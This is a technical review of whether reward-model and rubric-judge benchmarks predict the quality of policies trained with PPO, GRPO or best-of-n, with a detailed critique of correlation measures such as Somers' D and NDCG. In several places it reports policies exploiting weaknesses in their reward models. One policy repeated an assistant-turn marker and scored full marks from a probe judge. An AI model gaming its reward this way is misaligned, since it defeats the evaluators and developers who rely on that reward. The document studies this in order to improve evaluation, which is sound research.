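Frick and colleagues also tried several ways of combining accuracy across six kinds of prompt, including easy prompts, hard prompts, mathematics and code. They standardized the scores for each kind to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then compared the average of each reward model's scores with lower and higher quantiles.

In the experiment, measures near a reward model's minimum score across kinds of prompt predicted the Arena scores better than its average did, with a correlation that peaked at 0.80. The two can differ widely. For example, a reward model that scores 1, 1 and −2 on three kinds of prompt has the same average as one that scores 0 on all three, but a much lower minimum. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak.

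That explanation fits PPO better than DPO, which they used, because a policy trained with DPO gets no new scores to exploit. More likely, a reward model that is bad at, say, code supplies bad training pairs for code prompts, and Arena users then notice the bad code. Either explanation is relevant to criterion-following, because an average over many principles can hide one that the judge misapplies. The 0.80 figure is probably too high, though, because Frick and colleagues tried many combinations of measures and domains on the same nine policies.

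The result also depends heavily on the two Athene models, which Frick and several of his coauthors built. These models have the highest accuracy in the table and trained the best policies. Without them, the correlation between hard-prompt accuracy and Arena score falls from 0.71 to 0.28. Among the remaining seven, all well-regarded reward models, accuracy is a weak predictor of which one trains the better policy.

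RewardBench, the older benchmark, did even worse. Among these nine, higher RewardBench scores went with lower Arena scores. But Frick and colleagues had selected reward models that did well on RewardBench, reasoning that these would be the hardest to tell apart. A benchmark usually looks less predictive among models chosen for their high scores on it.

### RewardBench 2: best-of-n

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. About 70% of the prompts came from real users and had not been made public before, so reward models are less likely to have trained on them. Malik and colleagues checked the benchmark against best-of-n and PPO in two studies, and the results differ sharply.

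To test best-of-n, Malik and colleagues used Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak open model, to generate 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests of mathematics, code, knowledge, instruction-following and general quality. Each of 113 reward models then selected its highest-scoring response to each prompt, and the selected responses were graded as the model's answers. The correlation between a reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 and its average result over the seven tests was 0.87. Because this correlation is between averages, results on individual tests can be less predictable. The correlation was noticeably weaker for two of the tests, including IFEval, which tests explicit instructions much as a criterion-following benchmark does.

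With 113 reward models, this is the most solid correlation discussed so far. All of them chose from the same responses and nobody trained a policy, so differences between training runs couldn't affect the result. But sampling the responses from a weak model helped produce the correlation. Malik and colleagues chose that model after trying stronger ones, including Llama-3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5-7B Instruct, because more of the stronger models' 16 responses were correct, which left a good reward model less room to improve the results. A developer sampling from a strong model would probably see a lower correlation, at least on tests that the model mostly passes.

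### PPO and the cost of a different lineage

For PPO, Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models they had trained themselves and started every policy from Tulu 3 8B SFT. They tested each trained policy on nine tasks. The starting policy averaged 54.1, and the same model trained with DPO on similar preference data averaged 60.3. The 17 reward models fall into four groups:

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
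|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same lineage, trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same lineage, trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

A model's lineage is the chain of training stages that produced it. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, but different developers then trained them on different data. The three reward models in the bottom row started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They had the highest scores on RewardBench 2 and in best-of-16, yet they produced worse policies than any of the nine in the top row. The highest-scoring of the three, at 72.6 on RewardBench 2, raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5.

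Some of these reward models differ only in their starting model. When Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT on two preference datasets combined, the reward model scored 68.0 on the benchmark and its policy reached 60.4. Training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the same data with the same settings produced reward models that scored 72.6 and 72.1, and their policies reached 54.5 and 55.8. Starting from the Instruct model raised the benchmark score by about four points and lowered the policy's score by about five. Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting policy, and the gap remained.

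They did not establish why this happens, but they found that reward models slightly favour text from the model family they came from, which might pull the policy towards a style that doesn't suit it. The mismatched reward models could pick good responses in the best-of-16 tests, which used the same Tulu model that PPO started with, so their ranking of that model's initial responses was not the problem. The remaining possible causes are their judgments of the new responses that appear during training and the size of the differences between their scores. Best-of-n ignores the size of those differences, but according to the theory of reward variance it is important for reinforcement learning.

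It is also unclear how far the penalty extends. Malik and colleagues tested only one mismatch because they used only reward models that share the policy's tokenizer. Frick and colleagues' DPO results show no such penalty. InternLM2-7B-Reward, which is from a different model family than the Llama policy, produced one of the best policies, while Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which is from the same family, brought no improvement.

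RewardAnything and the policy it trained started from the same model, while Skywork was built on Llama. If the penalty also applies to GRPO, some of RewardAnything's advantage might have come from that shared starting model, and the difference between the two judges' RABench scores would explain less of the result.

Malik and colleagues recommend that developers who use PPO copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and train a new one from their own starting model on suitable prompts. Downloading the finished reward model is riskier. The advice is sensible, but it makes the leaderboard less useful because the ranking doesn't directly apply to the new model.

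### Screening out bad reward models without ranking good ones

Even with the lineage and prompts matched, RewardBench 2 scores did not predict which reward model would train the best policy. These are the nine reward models from the top row of the table, in order of benchmark score:

| RewardBench 2 | 68.5 | 68.0 | 64.9 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 59.9 | 58.9 | 55.5 | 49.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
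| After PPO | 59.8 | 60.4 | 59.9 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 59.6 | 60.3 | 60.7 | 60.2 |

The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest score. The lowest-scoring reward model, almost 19 points behind the highest-scoring one, also trained a slightly better policy than that model did. The Pearson correlation between score and policy performance is −0.26, or −0.22 without the lowest-scoring reward model. The scores gave no useful ranking of the reward models, though with so few policies and such small differences, the negative correlation isn't evidence that higher-scoring reward models produce worse policies.

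Adding the three reward models trained on reversed labels changes the correlation to 0.88. Their benchmark scores were 41.4, 22.1 and 6.1, and their policies reached 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0. All three bad reward models received low benchmark scores, in the same order as their policies' results.

Statisticians call part of this effect restricted range. A correlation depends on how much the scores vary as well as on how closely they track the outcome. Over the full range, the difference between a good reward model and a broken one is much larger than the random variation between training runs. Among reward models of similar quality, that variation can be as large as any difference the benchmark could predict. The policies trained with the nine reward models all finished within 1.2 points of each other, and two of them finished 0.8 points apart, at 59.5 and 60.3, even though their reward models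 had the same starting model, data and settings.

The narrow range explains only part of this result. A straight line fitted to all twelve reward models rises by about 0.3 points of policy performance for each benchmark point. If that slope held among the nine good ones, their policies would have differed by about 5.5 points, but the relation flattens. Once the reward model is good enough, something else seems to limit the policy, perhaps the starting model or the training prompts. Malik and colleagues note a similar finding by Ivison and colleagues, in which reward models with different accuracy trained similarly good PPO policies.

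They may have flattened the relation further by trying various settings for each reward model and reporting the best checkpoint from any point in training. If a policy improved at first and then began to exploit its reward model, the reported result would reflect the improvement but not the decline. A developer who can test many checkpoints can do the same, but one who trains for a fixed number of steps may find larger differences between reward models.

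Including the mismatched reward models makes the choice of range matter even more. Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results is 0.72, but it drops to −0.72 without the three trained on reversed labels. The negative correlation comes largely from the five mismatched reward models, which have high scores and poor PPO results. The benchmark is still informative about the remaining 14 models, since its scores have a correlation of about 0.65 with their best-of-16 results.

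Using another general benchmark would not have helped. Malik and colleagues ran the 17 reward models on RM-Bench, the original RewardBench and both parts of PPE, and the scores correlated with RewardBench 2 at 0.89 to 0.97. Among the nine matched reward models, these other benchmarks correlated with PPO results at −0.44 to 0.12. Agreement between benchmarks also depends partly on the range of scores. RewardBench 2 and PPE's human preferences correlate at 0.89 across all 17 reward models, but at 0.42 among the nine.

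A criterion-following benchmark could easily behave the same way, because restricted range can affect any benchmark, whatever it tests. The results in RewardAnything and RLBFF fit this pattern, though with only two cases that could be chance. The higher-scoring judge trained the better policy when the gap between judges was 19 points, but not when it was less than six. The score at which a judge is good enough will also differ between benchmarks. But developers mostly choose between judges near the top of a leaderboard, where the general benchmarks predicted PPO results worst.

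## Criterion benchmarks that report their own downstream correlation: IF-RewardBench and Personalized RewardBench

Two teams that built benchmarks around written criteria also tested whether the scores predict downstream performance. Wen and colleagues compared IF-RewardBench scores with best-of-8 selection results for 15 judges. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, compared theirs with best-of-16 and PPO results for six reward models. Both teams report a higher correlation than existing benchmarks achieve. They compared more judges than RewardAnything or RLBFF did, but only Ma, Gao and colleagues trained policies, and how strong their result looks depends on the correlation measure.

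### How IF-RewardBench ranks responses

IF-RewardBench has 842 instructions, each with a checklist of about five criteria taken from the instruction, such as a word limit or a required tone. The same language model wrote all the responses to a given instruction, so they differ less in style than responses from several models would. Two annotators marked each response against each criterion, and an inspector settled their disagreements. Where an instruction came with checking code, the code supplied the marks.

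In the checklist format, the judge gives a yes/no verdict on each criterion, and the response's score is the share of criteria it satisfies, as in a rubric with equal weights. Wen and colleagues base the reference order on Pareto dominance rather than on these averages, so a preferred response must meet every criterion the other meets and at least one more. Annotators then removed ambiguous preferences, for example where both responses broke a criterion but the lower-ranked one broke it less badly. They kept 71% of the candidate preferences, about 11 per instruction.

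The judge's ranking score is the tie-adjusted Kendall correlation between its scores and these preferences. In the bread example, a judge that overlooks the jargon gives response B full marks, so B ties with A and the judge gets no credit for that pair. Gemini-3-Pro had the best ranking score, 0.609, while people who had taken no part in the labelling reached 0.755.

Judges can also be tested in a comparison format without the checklist, where they read the instruction and pick the better response from each pair. Conventional reward models can't use the checklist, so they score each response directly. Every general language model tested both ways scored lower in the comparison format.

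Some of those low scores come from a disagreement over whether the developer or the user takes priority. In 50 of the instructions, the developer's standing rules can conflict with the user's request, and the reference labels are always based on the developer's rules. Most judges favored the user's request, so their correlation on these instructions was negative (−0.57 for GLM-4.6). The checklist avoids this problem because it lists only the criteria that count.

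### Fifteen judges and 300 new instructions

For the downstream check, Wen and colleagues sampled 300 new instructions from an online chat service and removed any that resembled the benchmark's. One of 16 language models wrote eight responses to each instruction. Annotators wrote checklists and marked the responses as they had for the benchmark. Each judge then picked the best response for each instruction, and its score was the average share of criteria that its picks met, according to the annotators.

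They compared these results with benchmark scores using Somers' D, which counts pairs of judges:

$$D = \frac{N_c - N_d}{N}$$

$N_c$ is the number of pairs of judges that the benchmark and the outcome put in the same order, $N_d$ is the number they put in opposite orders, and $N$ is the number whose outcomes differ. A pair that ties on the benchmark but not on the outcome counts only in $N$. A value of 1 means the benchmark orders every pair correctly, and 0 means it gets as many wrong as right.

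The rivals were the adversarial part of LLMBar, a set of human-labelled pairs; the instruction-following part of RewardBench 2; and IFBench, whose labels come from GPT-4o. The published scores for each judge give these values:

| Benchmark | Comparison format (15 judges) | Checklist format (12 judges) |
|---|---|---|
| IF-RewardBench | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| LLMBar | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| RewardBench 2, instruction-following | 0.61 | 0.73 |
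| IFBench | 0.58 | 0.72 |

In the comparison format, IF-RewardBench ordered 96 of the 105 pairs of judges correctly, while the other benchmarks ordered 83 to 85. IF-RewardBench still leads without the four judges that selected the best responses, with a Somers' D of 0.75 compared with 0.40 to 0.53 for the others. LLMBar probably does worse because it is too easy, since ten of the 15 judges scored between 81% and 89% on it.

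GLM-4.6 and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B show where the better correlation would have helped. All three rivals gave Skywork the higher score. IF-RewardBench gave GLM-4.6 0.270 and Skywork 0.133, and GLM-4.6 did select better responses, which satisfied 83.7% of their criteria compared with 81.7% for Skywork's. But a developer who simply wanted the top judge would have chosen Gemini-3-Flash on any of the four benchmarks. (GPT-5-mini turned out to select very slightly better responses, 85.7% against 85.4%.)

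IF-RewardBench's lead is small in the checklist format, which is closer to how a rubric reward works. It ordered 57 of 64 pairs of judges correctly, while the other benchmarks ordered 54 or 55. It also had an advantage, because its scores came from the same checklist format as the outcome, whereas the other benchmarks' scores came from judgments of whole responses. Wen and colleagues call their benchmark's correlation significantly higher but give no confidence interval. At least in the checklist format, a lead of two or three pairs is too small to support that claim.

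IF-RewardBench scores can help a developer choose between judges that use the same format, but they are a poor guide to which format to use. All 12 general language models ranked responses better on the benchmark with the checklist than without it, yet eight of the 12 selected better responses without it. GLM-4.6 scored 0.422 on the benchmark with the checklist and 0.270 without it, but its best-of-8 result was 81.7% with the checklist and 83.7% without it. Ties are a likely reason. A five-item checklist allows only six different scores, so several responses often share first place, and the best-of-8 result is then the average quality of the tied responses. The comparison format uses 28 comparisons to separate eight responses.

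### Selecting responses is close to what the benchmark already tests

The instructions in the downstream check were new, so a judge couldn't do well just by having seen them before. Otherwise, the check closely resembled the benchmark. Both gave the judge a set of responses from one model, used checklists that annotators had written or corrected, and defined quality as meeting the criteria. The benchmark score depends on how the judge orders all the responses, while best-of-8 depends only on its first choice. A judge that is good at one should still be good at the other, so a low correlation would have been surprising.

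The result is still useful to anyone who wants to select responses that follow instructions. The benchmark's scores predict how well judges select responses to requests from ordinary chat users, although only about a quarter of its instructions came directly from real use. Scores on existing instruction-following benchmarks predict this less well. However, nobody measured whether the selected responses were better in ways the checklists left out, such as accuracy on points the user hadn't mentioned.

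None of the 16 language models was trained using the judges' scores, so IF-RewardBench remains untested for reinforcement learning. The check does not show whether the scores differ enough within a group to drive GRPO, or whether a policy would exploit the judges' mistakes. A benchmark that predicts selection results may not predict training results, since RewardBench 2 scores closely tracked best-of-16 results but failed to rank well-matched reward models under PPO.

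### Six reward models and a very small policy

Personalized RewardBench includes reinforcement learning. It has 2,830 questions from real users, each with a list of points the user wanted an answer to cover. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that covered those points and one that avoided them. The reward model has to prefer the first without seeing the list or anything about the user.

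The accuracy therefore measures how well a reward model's general preferences match one person's, not how well it follows a given criterion. When Ma and colleagues gave Gemini-3-Flash the list as well as the user's history, it got 98% to 99% of the pairs right. The study is relevant to criterion-following mainly because of its outcome measure, in which another language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, graded the policies' responses on each point in the user's list.

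The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model. Ma and colleagues had each of six reward models select from 16 of its responses per question, then trained a copy of it with PPO using each reward model. They set the penalty for drifting from the starting policy, the $\lambda$ in the reinforcement-learning objective, to zero. This table averages the results over the benchmark's three subject areas:

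| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy (%) | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9 | 0.2261 | 0.3332 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5 | 0.1871 | 0.1419 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9 | 0.1904 | 0.1653 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8 | 0.1895 | 0.0933 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9 | 0.1793 | 0.0768 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4 | 0.2193 | 0.3287 |

Without response selection or training, the policy averaged 0.136. Selecting responses with any of the six reward models improved on that score, but training with two of them made the policy worse. The policy trained with InternLM2-20B scored below 0.01 in two of the three subject areas, and the one trained with Skywork-V2-8B scored 0.36 in one area and below 0.05 in the others. Training had no penalty for drifting from the original policy, so these two policies may have moved towards text that their reward models overrated, though Ma and colleagues don't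 investigate the cause.

InternLM2-1.8B scored barely above chance on the benchmark, yet the policy trained with it almost tied for first. One possible explanation is that the benchmark pairs two fluent responses from a strong model, while PPO on a tiny policy mostly requires telling poor responses from slightly less poor ones. A reward model could therefore be useful in PPO despite a low benchmark score.

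### Why NDCG is 0.93 when Spearman is 0.37

For PPO, Ma and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.3714 and a normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) of 0.9265. Both metrics compare the ranking of six reward models by benchmark accuracy with the ranking of the policies trained with them. From the most accurate reward model to the least, the policies ranked 1st, 4th, 3rd, 5th, 6th and 2nd.

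Spearman correlation treats every position alike. With $d$ as the difference between a reward model's two ranks, and $n$ as the number of reward models,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 22}{6 \times 35} = 0.3714$$

InternLM2-1.8B ranks last on the benchmark but second after PPO training, and this gap accounts for 16 of the 22 in the sum of squared rank differences. A random benchmark order would give a correlation at least this high about one time in four.

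NDCG gives most of the credit for the top of the list. In this study, the reward model with the best policy is worth $2^6 - 1 = 63$ points, the next is worth 31, and the others 15, 7, 3 and 1. The benchmark's order determines how much of each value counts. The value of the model in position $i$ is divided by $\log_2(i+1)$, so first place counts in full, second place counts for 63% and last place for 36%. The total is then divided by the total for a perfect order:

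$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{63 + \frac{7}{\log_2 3} + \frac{15}{\log_2 4} + \frac{3}{\log_2 5} + \frac{1}{\log_2 6} + \frac{31}{\log_2 7}}{63 + \frac{31}{\log_2 3} + \frac{15}{\log_2 4} + \frac{7}{\log_2 5} + \frac{3}{\log_2 6} + \frac{1}{\log_2 7}} = \frac{87.6}{94.6} = 0.9265$$

InternLM2-7B alone accounts for 63 of the 87.6 points. With six reward models, any order that puts the best one first has an NDCG of at least 0.90, even if the other five are in reverse order, and any other order scores at most 0.88. A completely reversed list still gets 0.50 and random lists average about 0.70, so 0.93 is less impressive than it would be on a scale that started at zero. It mainly indicates that the benchmark ranked the best reward model first, which a random order would do one time in six.

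A measure like this makes sense for a developer who will use only one reward model. That developer has little interest in whether the benchmark ranks the fourth-best and fifth-best models in the right order. This is a good reason to report directly that the benchmark found the best model, but it doesn't support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that accuracy on their benchmark is "a faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy.

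The Pearson correlation between benchmark accuracy and PPO result is −0.34. The Spearman correlation is 0.90 when InternLM2-1.8B is left out and −0.10 when InternLM2-7B is left out. Six reward models are too few to establish even whether the relation is positive.

Ma and colleagues compute a confidence interval for each reward model's benchmark accuracy from the roughly 1,000 pairs in each subject area, and conclude that the rankings are robust. But the intervals are about ±3 points, and the four reward models in the middle of the ranking are within 2.6 points of each other. More benchmark pairs would narrow the intervals, but the downstream correlation would still be computed from only six reward models, and the added pairs wouldn't show how much PPO results vary from run to run.

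Best-of-16 predicted the PPO ranking much better than benchmark accuracy did. The best-of-16 and PPO rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent models (Spearman correlation 0.94). With so few models, this result is only suggestive, and in the RewardBench 2 study the mismatched reward models did well in best-of-16 but badly in PPO. Still, selecting from the policy's own responses takes much less compute than training, and here it showed that InternLM2-1.8B was useful even though the benchmark had ranked it last.

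### Higher than which benchmarks, and by which measure

Ma and colleagues compared Personalized RewardBench with two sets of personal preferences, one from Chatbot Arena and one from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from people in many countries. For PPO, these two sets had NDCG values of 0.66 and 0.70, about what random orders would get, and Spearman correlations of 0.03 and 0.14. Personalized RewardBench did better on every measure, for both best-of-16 and PPO.

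Personalized RewardBench's Spearman correlation is 0.23 higher than PRISM's. Swapping the two lowest reward models in its own ranking would change its correlation by the same amount. It also had an advantage because Ma and colleagues evaluated the trained policies on its own questions, against the same users' lists, while the other benchmarks were used to predict results on questions that weren't theirs. The grader agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs, but one response in each pair deliberately avoided what the user wanted, so that agreement is little evidence of how well the grader judges the output of a small, possibly broken policy.

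Which benchmark better matches downstream results depends on the measure. Under Somers' D, IF-RewardBench scores 0.83, while Personalized RewardBench scores 0.33 for PPO, with 10 of 15 pairs in the right order, and 0.20 for best-of-16. Under NDCG, Personalized RewardBench scores higher, at 0.93. Applying the NDCG formula to the 15 judges in the comparison format gives IF-RewardBench 0.87, almost entirely because it ranks GPT-5-mini second instead of first. GPT-5-mini and the judge ranked above it differed by 0.3 percentage points in the quality of what they selected.

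Wen and colleagues' results therefore support their claim of a higher correlation for selecting responses that follow instructions, clearly in the comparison format and by a slim margin with checklists. Ma and colleagues' results support a narrower claim, that only their benchmark, of the three they tested, ranked the best of six reward models first. It also ranked the second-best model last.

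## A more accurate judge that trained a worse policy: the RaR-Science experiment

Xie and colleagues tested criterion-following more directly than any of the experiments so far. They measured how well five judges marked individual criteria, then trained one policy with each judge and kept everything else the same. The judge that agreed best with the reference verdicts produced the worst policy.

The experiment used RaR-Science, a set of science questions from Gunjal and colleagues in which each question has its own weighted rubric. One question gives the most probable speed of the molecules in a gas and the distance they travel between collisions, and asks for the average time between collisions. Its rubric has seven criteria, one of which requires converting the most probable speed into an average speed. GPT-4o, which supplied all the reference verdicts, gave 0.773 out of 1 to a response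 that skipped the conversion but met the other six criteria.

### Generative judges and probes

All five judges start from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. One is a generative judge, which reads the question, the response and one criterion, then writes 1 if the response satisfies the criterion and 0 if it doesn't.

The other four are probes. With a probe, the model reads almost the same prompt but writes nothing. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states, which it normally uses to predict the next word. Xie and colleagues took the hidden state at the end of the prompt and trained a simple linear classifier to predict GPT-4o's verdict from it, leaving the language model unchanged. The idea is that a small model may represent whether a response meets a criterion even if it is bad at writing the right verdict.

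The classifier returns a probability, which replaces the verdict in the rubric's weighted average. The bread rubric, for example, has weights of 3, 2 and 1. A generative judge that accepts all three criteria gives a reward of 1. A classifier that returns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 gives (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6) / 6, or about 0.82. As with RLBFF's judges, two responses that meet the same criteria can therefore get different scores, which makes exact ties less likely.

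Xie and colleagues measured criterion agreement on RaR-Science with macro-F1, the average of the F1 score for satisfied criteria and the F1 score for unsatisfied ones:

$$\text{macro-F1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(F_1^{\text{yes}} + F_1^{\text{no}}\right)$$

If responses satisfied 75% of the criteria, a judge that always answered yes would have an F1 of 0.86 on satisfied criteria and 0 on unsatisfied ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.43.

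The test covered 300 questions with two responses each, one from the original dataset and one from Qwen3-4B, giving 4,518 verdicts. With the 1.7B model, the probe scored 0.835 and the generative judge 0.443. The generative judge mostly erred by accepting criteria that the response did not meet. For example, it accepted a criterion requiring an explanation that fusion in stars releases energy by converting mass, though the response said only that stars fuse hydrogen into helium.

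### Five policies from one starting model

In the training experiment, Xie and colleagues trained every policy from Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on the same 1,600 questions, using four responses per question and eight questions per update. After 800 updates, or about four passes through the questions, GPT-4o graded each policy on 100 held-out questions. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 0.232.

| Judge | Macro-F1 | Final policy score | 95% interval for policy score |
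|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| 8B generative | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

All five judges improved the policy by a wide margin, so all five work as training rewards. But macro-F1 didn't predict which would work best. Its Pearson correlation with the policy score is −0.23 over the five judges and −0.24 over the four probes. With so few judges, neither figure is evidence that higher agreement makes a judge worse. But a developer who chose a judge by macro-F1 would have picked the 8B probe, whose policy scored 0.137 below the best one. They would also have dismissed the generative judge, which had by far the lowest macro-F1 but trained the second-best policy.

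One possible reason for the generative judge's success is that some errors count on the benchmark but cancel out in GRPO. If a judge wrongly accepts the same criterion in all four responses to a question, that is four errors on a benchmark. In GRPO, those errors raise all four scores by the same amount, so subtracting the group's average removes them. Errors do damage when they differ between responses to the same question. For example, if only some of the responses meet a criterion but the judge accepts it in all of them, it hides a real difference.

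This would suit a judge whose main fault is leniency, such as the 1.7B generative judge, which wrongly accepted criteria in 33.7% of its verdicts and wrongly rejected them in 4.2%. Xie and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for the 8B generative judge they used in training, and its better macro-F1 means it made fewer errors or more balanced ones.

The generative judge was also slower, spending almost 25 hours on scoring compared with 2.3 hours for the 1.7B probe. A small probe would therefore be attractive even if the two policies were equally good.

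### Scores bunched near the maximum

Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave nearly the same high score to every response in a group, leaving GRPO with little to compare. To check, they examined eight groups of four responses from the end of training for three of the judges:

| Judge | Average reward | Average standard deviation within a group | Groups with all four rewards above 0.95 | Final policy score |
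|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B probe | 0.911 | 0.032 | 12.5% | 0.643 |
| 8B probe | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 100% | 0.506 |
| 8B generative | 0.706 | 0.102 | 12.5% | 0.594 |

The 8B probe's scores had saturated: they had reached the top of the scale and could hardly rise further. This fits the explanation, since a judge that gives every response full marks can't guide further improvement. The other two judges fit it less well, because the generative judge's scores varied about three times as much within a group as the 1.7B probe's, but the policy trained with it scored lower. More variation evidently isn't always better, at least once there is enough of it.

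The explanation is also untested for the 4B probe, which had a higher macro-F1 than the 1.7B probe but trained a lower-scoring policy. Xie and colleagues don't report the 4B probe's scores within groups, so the claim that larger probes saturate depends on the 8B probe alone.

Another difficulty is that the figures come from update 800, when the 8B probe's policy had already improved from 0.232 to 0.506, so the probe must have given useful feedback earlier. Its scores may have varied at first and converged only as the policy learned to produce what the probe rewarded. Saturation would then be a result of training, and it would explain why the policy stopped improving but not what went wrong before that.

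The 8B probe seems to have become wrong as well as undiscriminating. It gave an average reward of 1.000 to responses from a policy that GPT-4o scored at 0.506. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different questions and GPT-4o's scores can fall slightly below zero. Xie and colleagues also describe a response from this policy that repeated the marker for the start of an assistant's turn. GPT-4o gave that response 0, which suggests that the policy may have been exploiting the probe's errors.

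It is unclear why a larger probe would saturate. A larger model's hidden state contains more numbers, which may let a linear classifier fit a small training set more closely and become overconfident. Xie and colleagues trained the reward probes on only 450 responses and used another 50 to choose the settings, but they did not test this explanation.

### What the theory of reward variance predicts

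Razin and colleagues provide the theory behind Xie and colleagues' explanation. They define reward variance as the variance of the judge's scores over the responses a policy would produce for one prompt, which equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such responses.

Their main theorem concerns the time $t$ that a policy needs to raise its average reward by a fixed amount. It gives a minimum:

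$$t \;\geq\; c \cdot \left(\text{average reward variance at the start}\right)^{-1/3}$$

The constant $c$ depends on the size of the improvement, the penalty for drifting from the starting policy, the maximum response length and the policy's architecture. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the judge's scores, because a policy that barely changes can't improve much on either.

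The proof starts from the softmax, the function that language models use to turn raw outputs into probabilities. The gradient of the average reward gives the direction and size of the next change to the policy's weights. With a softmax, this gradient shrinks as the reward variance shrinks. Razin and colleagues show that low variance also keeps the gradient's rate of change small, so a small gradient doesn't grow quickly once training begins.

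In Xie and colleagues' table, the generative judge's standard deviation is about 200 times that of the 8B probe, so its variance is about 40,000 times as large. The theorem uses the variance for the starting policy, which Xie and colleagues don't report. If the gap had been the same at the start of training, and everything else had been equal, the theorem's minimum time would be about 35 times longer with the 8B probe.

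A second theorem shows that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate judge that makes improvement as slow as one likes and an almost completely inaccurate judge that makes it fast. The accurate judge ranks all responses correctly but gives nearly the same score to all the likely ones. The inaccurate judge gives one good response a much higher score than everything else and ranks the rest incorrectly. The policy needs only that one response to improve, so the errors do no harm. A third theorem shows that the better of two judges can depend on the starting policy, because a judge may give clearly different scores to one policy's likely responses but not to another's.

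Razin and colleagues prove their theorems for an idealized form of training, with infinitely small steps and an exact gradient. Computing that gradient would require scoring every possible response. The second and third theorems also assume a tabular policy, which stores a separate adjustable number for each response to each prompt and so can't generalize from one response to another. The main theorem gives only a minimum time for improvement, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast improvement.

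### How well variance predicted early progress

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model, with six reward models. They treated the scores of a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as true quality. Five of the six learned from ArmoRM's preferences, with different shares of the training pairs coming from the policy itself. The sixth was ArmoRM with its scores squeezed together, so that it was perfectly accurate but had low variance. To prevent units from affecting the comparison, they first put all the reward models on the same scale. After one pass through the training prompts, the Pearson correlations were:

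| Property of the reward model | Correlation with rise in training reward | Correlation with rise in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' responses | −0.93 | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.68 | 0.94 |

The squeezed reward model has a large effect on the accuracy figures, because Razin and colleagues built it to be perfectly accurate but slow to improve the policy. They note that the relation between accuracy and improvement depends on which reward models are compared. Among the other five, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rose together, variance from 0.314 to 0.630 and accuracy from 58.7% to 66.0%, so those five can't show which of the two mattered. The evidence that variance matters apart from accuracy comes mainly from comparing the squeezed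 model with ArmoRM, which is a clean comparison because both rank responses in exactly the same order.

Accuracy on other models' responses is the closest match to what a benchmark measures. Ranking the same five reward models by this accuracy nearly reverses their ranking by variance. The reward model trained only on other models' responses was the most accurate on them, at 76.2%, and had the lowest variance for Pythia's own responses.

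High variance isn't enough either. In another experiment with four public reward models and several starting policies, the model that was least accurate on RewardBench had the highest variance for every policy. Training on it produced the fastest rise in its own reward, but true quality didn't rise to match. Accuracy also becomes more important as training continues. In the Pythia experiment, quality rose more slowly at first with ArmoRM's original scores than with some of the imperfect reward models, but with the imperfect ones it levelled off sooner and could then decline.

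### When a small spread weakens GRPO

The theory describes a policy that trains on the rewards themselves, whereas standard GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. Suppose four responses increase in quality from first to last. One judge scores them 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, and another scores them 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. The second judge's standard deviation (SD) is 28 times smaller. GRPO's two rescaling steps change the scores as follows:

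| Response | First judge's score | Minus average | Divided by SD | Second judge's score | Minus average | Divided by SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1.26 | 0.96 | −0.015 | −1.34 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.63 | 0.97 | −0.005 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 0.7 | +0.2 | +0.63 | 0.98 | +0.005 | +0.45 |
| 4 | 0.9 | +0.4 | +1.26 | 0.99 | +0.015 | +1.34 |

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, the two judges have nearly the same effect on the policy. Without that division, the second judge's scores would have far less effect. GRPO can learn from small score differences as well as from large ones if they are correct, so a small spread doesn't by itself remove the training signal.

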